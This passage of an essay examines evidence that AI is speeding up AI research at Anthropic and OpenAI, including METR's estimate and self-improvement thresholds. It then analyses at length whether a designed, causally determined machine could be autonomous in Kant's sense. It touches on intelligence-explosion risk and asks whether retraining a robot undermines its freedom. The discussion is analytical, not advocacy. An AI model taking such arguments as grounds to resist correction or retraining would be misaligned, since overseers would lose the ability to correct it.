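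Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate supports her, but it doesn't measure quite what the policy describes. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy covers overall capabilities. METR also compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace the company had sustained. If that pace was faster than the average, doubling the average would not be enough. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration. Even if everyone agreed on the wording, the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic's pace has doubled.

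OpenAI set a much higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Its most serious level of self-improvement required either an AI research scientist better than any human or AI that produced new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Doubling the pace of progress would therefore have been a warning sign at Anthropic but well short of OpenAI's top level.

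### Whether the pace will keep rising

If a company's pace of progress doubles once and then stays the same, the company is not in an intelligence explosion, because its progress is no longer accelerating. METR's main figure compares two periods, so by itself it doesn't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on the balance that the growth equation describes. An uplift of 10 today doesn't establish how much the next model will add.

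METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody outside the two organisations can check which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

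The result surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised and made only minor changes to his forecasts. The failed predictions are a reason to take faster scenarios more seriously, but the experts who made them may misjudge the next year in either direction.

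### AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them

All of this is evidence that AI helps people build AI, but the evidence that AI can build AI without people is much weaker. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. However, The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

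Researchers may still be necessary even when uplift is high, because uplift measures how much more people produce with AI. If researchers spend their remaining time choosing which experiments to run, and AI is bad at that, they might be ten times as productive with AI even though AI alone would make no progress.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its R&D Automation Index to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate would be too high if those models overrated their own contributions.

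Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year. But companies tend to automate the easiest work first, so the rise to 26% may be a poor guide to how long the last few tasks will take.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when the agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene more than half the time. If that was still true in October, when the agents succeeded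 at 35% of these tasks, they completed fewer than 18% without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a much more independent system, by March 2028.

AI agents did badly in the most direct test of whether they can do research independently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, the judges already had their own answers to the questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. But the results fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI does much of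 the work and people still decide what is worth doing.

People could remain essential in this way while progress became dangerously fast. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility because it concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. With an uplift of 10, a team does a year's research in about five weeks and has only those five weeks to notice problems.

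## What Kant requires of a rational and autonomous agent

Even an AI system that carried out research entirely on its own would have Kantian autonomy only if it acted on the right kind of principle. Kant explains this requirement mainly in the *Groundwork*. Numbers such as 4:412 give the volume and page in the Academy edition of his works, and most translations print them in the margin.

### Conforming to a law and acting on one

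Kant wrote that a being has a will if it can act on its *representation*, or idea, of a law and not merely conform to one (4:412). Imagine a chess set whose bishops slide in diagonal grooves. A gust of air can only push a bishop along its diagonal, so the bishop always conforms to the rule. A player with an ordinary board moves her bishop diagonally because she knows the rule and takes it to apply to her. She can also make a mistake, notice it and take the move back.

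Her maxim, the principle she acts on, might be "When I am bored on a Sunday, I will play chess to pass the time". Kant called a maxim subjective because it depends on the agent's circumstances, including her wishes and often her ignorance, whereas a practical law holds for every rational being (4:420–421).

Acting on a principle isn't enough for autonomy. Kant describes a merchant who charges a child the same price as anyone else because a reputation for fair prices is good for trade (4:397). He acts on a principle, but that principle is self-interest. Kant also thought that even the strictest self-examination could never rule out a hidden selfish motive (4:407), so even an honest merchant couldn't be sure of his own motives.

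### Two kinds of imperative

People don't always do what they have good reason to do, so for them practical principles take the form of commands, expressed with the word "ought". A perfectly good will would need no commands, because it would follow the same principles by its own nature (4:413–414).

A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something else. In Kant's example from geometry, anyone who wants to divide a line exactly in half must draw two arcs from its ends (4:417). Someone who doesn't want to divide the line can ignore this rule. Everyone wants to be happy, but rules for doing so are only advice, because nobody knows what would make them happy. For example, wealth may bring envy, and a long life may be a long misery (4:418).

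A categorical imperative commands an action regardless of what the agent wants. Kant thought he could work out its content from this alone. If the command can't depend on any particular end, all it can require is that the agent's maxim be fit to serve as a law for everyone (4:420–421). From this he derives the universal-law test, which asks whether the agent could will that everyone act on her maxim. Some commentators think he skips a step, because a being could accept that it must obey universal laws without accepting this test for finding them.

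### The lying promise

The borrower in Kant's own example, who knows he will never be able to repay the money (4:422), applies the test in these steps:

1. He states his maxim: when I think I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, although I know I never will.
2. He imagines this maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who feels short of money makes such promises.
3. He works out what that world would be like. Nobody there would believe a promise to repay, and people would laugh at it as an empty pretence.
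4. He asks whether his maxim could work in that world. It couldn't, because his plan is to get the money by being believed.
5. He concludes that he can't will the maxim and the universal law together, so he must not act on the maxim.

One lie would not make lending collapse, and the man isn't predicting that it will. His plan works only because most people don't act as he does. Kant wrote that when we do wrong, we want the opposite of our maxim to remain the law for everyone, but make an exception for ourselves (4:424).

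A person who refrained from lying only to keep others' trust would be deciding by the lie's expected effects, which in other circumstances might favour lying (4:402–403). The universal-law test gives the same result however likely he is to escape the consequences.

A maxim can also fail because a person can't will that everyone follow it. Suppose a comfortable man decides never to help anyone in need. A world in which everyone lived like that could exist without contradiction, but Kant argued that the man can't will it, because he will sometimes need help himself and would be depriving himself of it (4:423).

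The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that the test is useless without a rule for describing the action. If the borrower's maxim is to make lying promises only on the third Tuesday of March and only to lenders with red hair, everyone could act on it and lending would survive. The usual reply is that this isn't his real maxim, since he would also lie on other days and to other lenders. The reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to know the agent's real maxim before applying the test, which is one reason the test is hard to program.

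Kant also expressed the moral law as a command to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means (4:429). The lying promise fails here too, because the lender can't share the purpose of an action that depends on deceiving him (4:429–430). "Humanity" here means rational nature, not the human species. In particular, it means the capacity to set ends, choose means to them and organise them into a whole.

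### Giving oneself the law

Kant wrote that earlier philosophers saw that duty binds people to laws, but did not realize that people are subject only to laws of their own making (4:432). If a law comes from somewhere else, a person needs an interest in obeying it, such as hope of a reward or fear of punishment, and the law does not bind anyone who lacks that interest. A categorical imperative must bind people regardless of their interests, so its authority must come from the agent's own will (4:431–433). The will is then a law to itself, whatever the properties of the things the agent wants (4:440).

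In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), Andrews Reath distinguishes a negative and a positive side of autonomy. On the negative side, no desire, convention, authority or divine command gives a rational agent a reason unless the agent takes it as one. On the positive side, rational deliberation itself produces principles with authority over everyone who deliberates. Reath adds that an autonomous agent must be able to question any reason someone offers it and be moved by reasons that don't depend on its desires or existing values.

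A person can learn a moral rule from someone else and still follow it autonomously. Kant later distinguished the legislator of a law, who announces it and attaches penalties, from its author, whose will creates the obligation. He allowed that God could be the legislator of the moral law, but its author can only be the being it obligates. A child who learned from her parents not to lie can therefore make the rule her own law if she sees for herself why a maxim of lying fails.

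Heteronomy is a broad category for Kant. It includes the person who avoids lying to protect his reputation (4:441). It also includes any moral theory based on happiness, sympathy, an ideal of perfection or God's will (4:442–443), because these theories make the law depend on something outside the will's own lawgiving.

Doing as one likes is heteronomous for the same reason. Suppose a man inherits a fortune and spends every day doing whatever he feels like. Nobody gives him orders, but his wants come from his body, his upbringing and the advertisements he has seen, and if they changed, all his reasons would change with them. Kant wrote that in such a case nature gives the law through an alien impulse (4:444). He didn't object to wants themselves, since any action compatible with autonomy is permissible (4:439). The man may go sailing because he enjoys it, but he is heteronomous if enjoyment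 alone always decides what he does, so that he would just as happily take somebody else's boat without permission.

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that if people are free only when they act on the moral law, then thieves are not free when they steal, and it seems wrong to blame them. Reath's account suggests an answer. For Kant, autonomy is primarily a capacity that persons have, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls single actions autonomous only in a derivative sense. A thief, unlike a falling roof tile, has this capacity even when he fails to use it, so the theft is still his fault.

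For an action to have moral worth, the agent must be moved by the moral law as well as know it. Kant called this motive respect and defined duty as the necessity of acting from it (4:400). Respect is a feeling, but he thought reason produces it, whereas inclination and fear come from how things affect us (4:401n). A being that could tell permissible maxims from impermissible ones, but was indifferent to the result, would understand the law without being moved by it.

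### The idea of freedom

An agent can give itself a law only if it is free, so Kant needed a reason to think that rational beings are free. He first defined freedom negatively, as a will's ability to act without outside causes determining it. But he thought a will that followed no law would be absurd, so he argued that a free will must follow a law it gives itself, which is autonomy. He concluded that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same (4:446–447).

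This connects the two concepts but doesn't show that anyone is free. Kant next argued that a rational being can't regard its own judgements as steered from outside, because it would then have to attribute them to an impulse rather than to its reason (4:448). Suppose a juror learns that a drug in her lunch caused her to find the defendant guilty. She can no longer treat the verdict as her conclusion from the evidence. She has to weigh the evidence again, and while she does so she must assume that her judgement depends on the evidence and her own reasoning. The same applies to decisions about what to do. A rational being therefore has to act under the idea of freedom, and Kant concluded that it is bound by every law that would bind a free being.

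Kant claimed only that such a being is free "in a practical respect", and in a footnote he left open whether freedom can be proved theoretically (4:448n). He also noticed that he seemed to be arguing in a circle, assuming that we are free because we are under the moral law, and that we are under the law because we are free (4:450). He answered that a person can view herself from two standpoints. She falls under natural laws as part of the world of the senses, and under laws of reason alone as an intelligence, which belongs to a world that only thought can reach (4:452). This answer relies on his earlier claim, in the third antinomy of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that freedom and natural causation need not conflict.

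### The fact of reason

Three years later, Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) argued instead that we learn of our freedom through the moral law. Kant imagines a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person (5:30). The man may not know whether he would be brave enough to refuse, but he must admit that he *could*. He judges that he can because he is aware that he ought to. Kant called this consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" (5:31), which we don't derive from any earlier premise or from experience.

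In Kleingeld's (2010) reconstruction in *Moral consciousness and the ‘fact of reason’*, Kant's argument isn't circular, because its two steps establish different things and it starts only from our awareness of the moral law. That awareness gives us grounds to believe that we are free. Since freedom and an unconditional law imply each other, our freedom then shows that the law really does bind us.

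Critics have attacked that starting point ever since, because people could feel bound by duties and be mistaken. Paul Guyer has called the appeal to a fact of reason "footstamping", and Allen Wood has called it "moralistic bluster". Kleingeld thinks a consistent reading can answer the main criticisms, but doesn't claim that this fully justifies freedom and morality. The argument is probably most convincing to someone who already recognises the authority of duty. Kant would not have seen this as much of a problem, since he believed that we become aware of the moral law as soon as we form maxims.

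Scholars disagree even about the word "fact". In Kant's time *Factum* could mean a deed, and Marcus Willaschek takes the fact of reason to be reason's activity of producing the consciousness of obligation. Kleingeld finds this reading attractive, although it doesn't fit every passage equally well. If it is right, a being could not acquire the fact of reason just by storing the sentence "I ought not to lie". *Kant's Two Facts of Reason* argues that Kant used the term for two separate things: our awareness of what the law requires and the supreme authority we give it when we deliberate. Someone could know exactly what morality demands and still treat it as one consideration among many.

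### Judgement and the "I think"

Kant's theory of knowledge also depends on the difference between what happens to a mind and what the mind does. Colours and shapes arrive through the senses, but to judge that they belong to a coffee mug, a person has to bring them together under a concept. PhilPapers' summary of Kant's philosophy of mind calls judgement the mind's paradigmatic activity. Kant calls this kind of activity spontaneity, meaning that it originates in the mind, not that it is impulsive.

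To combine thoughts, a single thinker has to have them all. Suppose Anna knows that the shop shuts at five and Ben knows that it is ten past five. Neither knows that the shop is shut. If Ben tells Anna the time, she can draw that conclusion, because both thoughts are now hers. *From Kant's Critique* reprints a passage in which Kant argues that it must be possible for "I think" to accompany every representation I have. Otherwise the representation "would be nothing to me" (*Critique of Pure Reason*, second edition, B132). Kant called this self-consciousness apperception. He required only that the "I think" *could* accompany each thought, so a driver who stops at a red light while planning dinner still meets this requirement.

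Actions need this unity too. To have a maxim to test, a man considering a lying promise must think of himself as both the person who is short of money today and the person who won't repay the loan next year.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* says that Kant modeled the mind as a complex set of abilities, and that he held a functionalist view almost 200 years before philosophers gave it that name. Functionalists define mental states by what those states do, regardless of what the mind is made of. In Kim and Schönecker's collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Tobias Schlicht explains that Andrew Brook supports this reading by citing Kant's refusal to say what the mind really consists of. If Brook is right, Kant's theory doesn't exclude a mind made of silicon.

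Schlicht doubts that Kant would have accepted this. He quotes Henry Allison's objection that even a very elaborate information-processing procedure would lack the "self-conscious, apperceptive character" of thought. It is also unclear whether a physical mechanism could perform every function Kant assigns to the mind, especially spontaneity. Scholars disagree about whether that spontaneity is absolute or only relative, and so about whether earlier events could cause an act of understanding. Kant's use of "intelligence" also differs from modern usage. As Schlicht notes in Kim and Schönecker's volume, calling a creature an intelligence in Kant's sense means regarding it as free and capable of determining itself.

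### Five conditions

Kant never set out a checklist, but his texts support five conditions for a rational and autonomous agent:

1. It forms maxims, which means that it acts on principles it represents to itself.
2. It has a unified self-consciousness, so that it can recognise its various thoughts as the thoughts of one thinker.
3. It sets its own ends, which Kant says distinguishes rational nature from everything else (4:437).
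4. The moral law itself can move it, without help from a reward, a penalty or a liking for the result.
5. It acts under the idea of freedom, treating its judgements as its own when it decides what to do.

A being that could set ends, the third condition, would not necessarily be able to give itself moral laws, the fourth. Kant assigned these capacities to different predispositions, which he called humanity and personality respectively.

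Interpreters disagree about whether these claims describe only how an agent must regard itself when it deliberates (the practical reading) or also what the agent really is (the metaphysical reading).

Christine Korsgaard gives a practical reading of all five. In her view, forming maxims and setting ends begin when a person steps back from an impulse and asks whether it is a reason to act, a question the person answers by using the moral law. She treats the unity of the self as practical because someone with one body has to act as one agent. To explain the idea of freedom, she imagines a person who knows that a device in her brain will control her every move today. Knowing this doesn't help the person decide what to do, so she still has to choose as if she were free.

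Allison is harder to classify. He holds that a desire can move a rational agent only if the agent adopts it into a maxim, and that this adoption is spontaneous in a way no causal explanation can account for. His view makes the first, third and fifth conditions more demanding than Korsgaard's does. The second condition requires a similar spontaneity in thought, and the fourth also requires that the agent can have a motive independent of all its desires. But Allison denies that any of this requires a separate realm of free souls. He takes Kant's two standpoints to be two ways of considering the same person, so his reading is not metaphysical in the traditional sense.

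Karl Ameriks goes further, at least on the second condition. Schlicht reports that Ameriks attributes to Kant the view that whatever underlies the mind is not material. Schlicht objects that this would require knowledge of things in themselves, which Kant said nobody can have.

The *Groundwork* contains passages that each side can cite. The footnote at 4:448 supports the practical reading of the fifth condition, because Kant says there that the moral law binds any being that has to act under the idea of freedom, whether or not its freedom is proved theoretically. But five pages later he says that the world of understanding contains the ground of the world of the senses and of its laws (4:453), which is hard to read as a claim only about how people must think of themselves.

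## Whether a made and causally determined machine could be free

Everything a computer does has a physical cause, and people made the computer. Either fact might seem to rule out Kantian autonomy. These are separate objections, because a wild animal's behavior also has physical causes, though nobody made the animal. Kant had to answer both objections for human beings, since he believed that natural causes determine everything people do and that God created people.

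### The third antinomy

An antinomy is a pair of contradictory claims that reason seems able to prove equally well. Kant's third antinomy (A444/B472) is about freedom, and *From Kant's Critique of Pure Reason* includes both its proofs. Each proof starts by assuming that the opposing claim is true.

The thesis is that some causes can begin a series of events by themselves:

1. Suppose that everything happens through natural causes alone.
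2. Then every event follows from an earlier state. That state must itself have come about at some time, because if it had always existed, so would its effect.
3. It therefore needs an earlier cause, which needs a still earlier one, and the series of causes is never complete.
4. But it is a law of nature that nothing happens without a sufficient cause, and an incomplete series never provides one.
5. So there must be a cause that no earlier cause sets to work.

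The antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything follows laws of nature:

1. Suppose that a free cause begins a series of events.
2. Before it acts, it is in a state of not acting.
3. Nothing in that state leads to the act, or the act would not be a true beginning.
4. So the act comes after the earlier state without following from it. This breaks the law of cause and effect that joins events into a single experience.
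5. So nobody could ever find such a cause in experience, and it is a fiction.

The fourth step of the thesis is doubtful. A domino falls because the previous one hit it, and this seems to explain the fall whether or not the row had a first domino. Kant thought both sides wrongly assumed that we experience things as they are in themselves, so he did not want readers to choose between the proofs.

Kant held that we experience only appearances, meaning things as minds like ours perceive them. He took space and time to belong to our way of perceiving, not to things in themselves. If so, both claims can be true. Every event has an earlier natural cause, as the antithesis requires, and the same event may also depend on a cause outside time. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant calls an agent's observable pattern of behaviour its empirical character. This is the appearance of the agent's intelligible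 character, which is what the agent is in itself.

Kant illustrates this with a malicious lie that causes confusion in society. We can trace the lie to a bad education, bad company and a temperament with little shame, and we may believe these determined it. We still blame the liar as if none of that had happened, because we think reason could and should have led him to act otherwise. Kant accepts that complete knowledge of people's observable characters would let us predict every human action with certainty.

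If Kant is right, a complete record of a computer's physical states would not prove that the computer was unfree, since a complete record of a person's brain states would not prove that the person was unfree. But Kant said he had shown only that freedom doesn't conflict with nature, not that it is real or even possible. His argument therefore removes one objection to the idea of a free machine, but gives no reason to believe that a machine could be free.

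Randomness would not provide such a reason. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Ware (2023) reports in *Kant on Freedom* that Kant's early critics thought his theory made the will either strictly necessary, because the moral law governs it, or a matter of blind chance. Ware replies that for Kant the moral law *is* the causal law of a free will. A robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to return a lost wallet would be less predictable than one that always returned it, but no closer to acting on that law.

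### Two worlds or two aspects

Readers have never agreed on what Kant meant by appearances and things in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* says there is probably no major question of Kant interpretation with so little consensus. The two-world reading treats an appearance and a thing in itself as two distinct entities, while the two-aspect reading treats them as one thing considered in two ways. Allison (2011) says in *Transcendental Realism, Empirical Realism and Transcendental Idealism* that he has long been associated with the two-aspect reading.

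On the two-world reading, nobody could investigate whether a machine is free. The machine's chips and electrical signals are appearances, and if it is free, that is because a further, unobservable entity grounds what the chips do. Engineers could not knowingly install such an entity or check whether one was there. We cannot check for one in other people either, since their brains are appearances too. Kant said that we can never determine how much even of our own character comes from freedom and how much from nature.

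On the two-aspect reading, freedom does not require an extra entity. A machine can be a causally determined thing from one standpoint and a free agent from the other, just as a person can. But even a paving stone has a second aspect, so we also need grounds for regarding the machine as something that acts on reasons. Kant thought that we have no such grounds for lifeless things or animals. Human beings have them in their own case because they know themselves through apperception, the self-consciousness expressed by "I think", as well as through the senses.

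A machine that did have apperception would have the same grounds as a person for regarding itself as free, though its engineers might be unable to tell. *Two Worlds and Two Aspects* (2015) tries to reconcile the readings by holding that things in themselves are distinct from appearances but can be considered both as they are and as they appear. This doesn't help the engineers, who would still have access only to the appearances.

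### The freedom of a turnspit

Some philosophers of Kant's time had a simpler solution. They called an action free if its causes lay inside the agent. On this view, a clock's motion is free compared with that of a cart that someone has to push, because the clock moves its own hands. Likewise, a person acts freely when her own ideas and desires produce the action, even if earlier events produced them.

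In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant calls this a "wretched subterfuge". He argues that if the inner causes result from earlier events, they are not in the agent's power when she acts. He thinks it makes no difference whether those causes are springs and wheels or thoughts, so a being driven by its ideas would have only the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up (5:97).

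Operational autonomy is freedom of this comparative kind. An AI agent that works for a week without instructions, because of goals and plans stored in its memory, is free only in the way a turnspit is, though its inner causes are far more sophisticated. Working for a year or reasoning more like a human would not change this. Kant thought that even human psychology, considered only as a series of events in time, gives people no more freedom than the turnspit has.

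Many philosophers today are compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. They would reject Kant's criticism, and they can more easily allow that a machine could be free, since it would only need the right kind of inner causes. But they would mean something different by freedom than Kant did.

### Sahu's argument from rationality

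Sahu considers a route from Kant's own view to autonomous machines. It has roughly these steps:

1. For Kant, rationality is the only thing that gives human beings autonomy.
2. An agent is rational if and only if it has a universalizable logical explanation of its action that justifies the action as right.
3. Suppose that people are rational because patterns in their brains follow certain abstract rules.
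4. Then an artificial neural network that copied these patterns could follow the same rules.
5. So an artificial agent could be rational, and therefore autonomous.

The meaning of "rationality" changes during Sahu's argument. Sahu distinguishes Kant's conception of reason from the naturalized rationality he finds in Willard Quine, Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske, whose norms depend on empirical facts. The third and fourth steps are plausible for naturalized rationality, but the first is true only of Kant's kind. Sahu knows that Kantians deny that reason has any mechanistic explanation. He answers that the term is ambiguous and that they have given no satisfactory account of it. That complaint may be fair, but it does not justify replacing Kant's concept with the naturalized one.

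Suppose a company's software rejects an employee's claim for a £60 dinner and prints the justification that nobody may claim more than £50 for a meal. This justification is universal and logical. If someone had mistyped the limit as £5, the software would reject a claim for a £6 sandwich with an equally universal and logical justification. An accountant could question whether £5 was a sensible limit, but the software only applies it. Sahu could require the rule to be right as well as universal, as his definition suggests, but he would then need to explain how a machine recognises that a rule is right.

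Kant thought that no description of nature could establish what ought to be. He wrote that asking what ought to happen in nature is as absurd as asking what properties a circle ought to have. We could therefore learn from a full description of a neural network which justifications it produces, but not which ones it ought to accept.

But the same is true of a full description of the accountant's brain, and Kant did not conclude that people lack reason. So a weaker version of Sahu's argument survives. If a person whose body is a determined part of nature can be rational in Kant's sense, being determined doesn't prevent a machine from being rational too. The weaker version doesn't show that copying the brain's patterns would also copy reason. On the two-aspect reading, it would be hard to justify treating an exact copy of a brain differently from the original. On the two-world reading, the copy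 might have no free self behind it without anyone ever knowing.

Sahu himself doesn't accept that machines could be autonomous. He concludes that autonomy requires first-person experience as well as rationality, and he thinks only living organisms have such experience. He compares a superintelligence to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. He considers this a better objection than any from Kant. But he gives little argument that only living things can have experience, and Kant would not consider experience enough for autonomy, since a being could feel things without acting on any principle.

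### The argument that design makes a machine heteronomous

Others think that Kant's philosophy clearly excludes autonomous machines, because of where their principles come from. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argues as follows:

1. A will is free and moral only if it determines itself, without anything external determining it.
2. The people who develop an AI system determine what it does, so its "will" is really theirs.
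3. The system is therefore heteronomous, and can have neither moral understanding nor a sense of duty.

She adds that if people ever built a system capable of moral judgement, they would have given it this capacity for their own purposes. She regards any behaviour the developers didn't expect as a mistake for them to correct, not as a sign that the system has a will. Çilingir (2024), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence as a Moral Agent in Kant's Ethics*, similarly argues that current AI acts according to tasks programmers impose on it and never from duty.

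Fedotova supports her argument with a passage in which Kant imagines a human being as an automaton that God has built and wound up (5:101). He compares it to the work of Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century inventor who built mechanical figures, including a flute player. Self-consciousness would make the human being a *thinking* automaton. It would feel that its actions began with itself, but it would be wrong, because their ultimate cause would lie "in a foreign hand", however many of their causes were internal. The passage also describes an AI system well if we replace God with the company that built the system.

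However, Kant was describing what people would be if time were real in itself, which he denied. He thought that God creates people as things in themselves and does not cause their actions in time, so being created "cannot make the slightest difference" to their freedom. Kant therefore did not believe that having a maker always excludes autonomy.

Engineers can't claim quite the same excuse as God, because they work on silicon and software, which are appearances, and their work is among the natural causes of the machine's later behaviour. But parents are also among the natural causes of what their children do. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that nobody can understand how a physical process could produce a free being, but that parents must regard their child as one (6:280). He also wrote that parents may not destroy a child as if they had manufactured it, because a free being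 can't be manufactured. A critic of machine autonomy could reasonably quote this remark, since a robot is manufactured. But Kant gave no further argument for it there, and he wasn't considering a product that could reason.

The more general reply to Fedotova is that people also have causes they didn't choose. Nobody picks their genes, their first language or the parents who teach them right from wrong. Kant discusses children who behave very badly from an early age, despite an education that did others good. He observes that people consider them born villains, yet everyone, including the children themselves, still holds them responsible.

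If Fedotova's first premise is about the history of a will, no person's will passes its test. The premise is more plausible if it is about the grounds on which a will acts, since Kant allowed that people can adopt a rule they were taught as their own. But her second premise is about the system's history, namely who made it and why. On the more plausible reading, the two premises therefore don't connect, much as Sahu's don't. To repair the argument, Fedotova would have to show that no system can come to see for itself why a principle people gave it is right.

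### Manipulated people and designed robots

A defender of the argument could answer that having another agent design your values is a special case. Philosophers have explored this idea with stories about manipulation, mostly asking whether the manipulated person is morally responsible. That is a different question from whether he is autonomous in Kant's sense, but the two are closely connected because Kant thought nobody could be responsible without being free.

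Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) has four cases in which Professor Plum kills someone for his own advantage:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and this leads him to the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
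4. Nobody manipulates Plum. He is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything.

In each case, Plum wants to do what he does, thinks about it and could respond to some reasons against it. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. Pereboom then argues that no case differs from the next in a way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, where he is an ordinary person in a determined world. The philosopher Michael McKenna replies that we can start from the fourth case instead. If it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility there, and the cases don't differ in any important way, then it isn't obvious in the first case either.

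Alfred Mele's 2006 zygote argument removes the direct control. A goddess, Diana, wants an event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic world, so she works out which fertilised egg would grow into a man who brings the event about, and assembles it atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up normally, has excellent self-control, and thirty years later decides after careful thought to do what Diana planned. If Diana's plan means that Ernie isn't free, and his egg doesn't differ in any important way from other eggs in that world, then nobody there is free. Mele presents the argument without fully endorsing it.

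These stories give only limited support to the case against machines, because Pereboom's argument and the zygote argument both depend on the claim that design is no worse for freedom than ordinary causation. Anyone who uses them to show that a robot is unfree must accept that ordinary people in a determined world are unfree too, as Pereboom does. Kant would have agreed that Plum has only a turnspit's freedom if there is nothing more to him than the events that determine him, but Kant thought there is more to every person.

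Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that design matters. They grant for the sake of argument that a robot could have every capacity a moral agent needs, but claim that its history would still deprive it of autonomy. They rely on an earlier theory of Mele's, which he illustrates with two philosophers. Ann has become devoted to her work over many years. Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The two women now think alike, but Beth isn't autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and she can't get rid of what they installed. Hakli and Mäkelä think engineers do something similar to a robot.

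But Beth already had values and the ability to reflect on them, and the brainwashers overrode both. A robot that has never been switched on has neither, so its engineers have nothing to override. In this respect the robot is more like a newborn baby than like Beth. The comparison with Beth fits a robot that can reflect on its values but can't change them because its engineers have locked them. It fits much less well if the robot can spend years examining and revising the values it started with. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the engineers also designed the way it revises them. But this makes the robot like Ernie, and the zygote argument then counts against people's freedom as much as robots'.

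### Removing the human designer

If human design is what makes a machine heteronomous, a machine without a human designer might escape. Consider four things that share what they have with a neighbour in need:

- **A programmed robot.** An engineer wrote a rule that it must give some of its battery charge to any robot that has run out.
- **A trained robot.** Engineers rewarded a group of warehouse robots for the number of parcels they moved. The robots started sharing charge because it increased the total, though nobody had thought of this.
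- **A robot designed by another machine.** An AI system chose its body, its training and its goals, and the robot shares charge because that system rewarded sharing.
- **A vampire bat.** It brings up some of the blood it has drunk to feed a hungry companion. Natural selection favoured this behaviour, and nobody designed it.

Fedotova's argument fits the programmed robot best, since its rule came directly from a person. It fits the trained robot less well, because the engineers never intended that robot to share. She could call the sharing an accident they chose not to correct. But parents also tolerate or correct habits they never intended their children to have, and this doesn't make the habits the parents' own.

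The third robot isn't free just because a machine designed it. If people gave the first machine its goals, the chain of causes still leads back to them, and Kant's passage on Vaucanson explicitly allows for a long series of internal causes. Even a self-modifying system that had changed beyond recognition would have begun with people's choices. And if the designing machine had become independent of people, the robot's goals would still come from that machine's plan.

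The bat has no designer, yet Kant would not call it autonomous, because he held that sensuous impulses compel animals, whereas they move people without compelling them. The absence of a designer is therefore not enough for autonomy, and on Kant's view of creation, having a designer doesn't rule it out. As far as these descriptions go, none of the four shares because it recognises a principle that would hold for anyone in its position.

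Section 65 of *Kant's Critique of Judgement* draws another distinction between machines and living things. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it. A watch can't make other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. A tree produces other trees, turns the matter it absorbs into its own material and keeps itself alive through its leaves, which it also produces. Kant concluded that a machine has only moving power, whereas an organism also has formative power.

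Software has made this distinction less sharp. A program can copy itself and restore its damaged files, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could produce altered versions of its own code. But a program still can't make its own hardware and depends on chips from factories it doesn't run. Even doing everything a tree does would not make a machine autonomous, because a tree has no will, and Kant did not make growth or self-repair a condition of having one. He also described formative power as part of how humans have to judge organisms, and did not claim that mechanical causes could never produce them.

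A machine's freedom may depend more on who controls it later than on who made it. If engineers retrain a robot whenever they dislike its conclusions, it keeps its principles only as long as the engineers approve of them. This is close to Pereboom's first case, and it could happen to any robot, even one that evolved without a designer.

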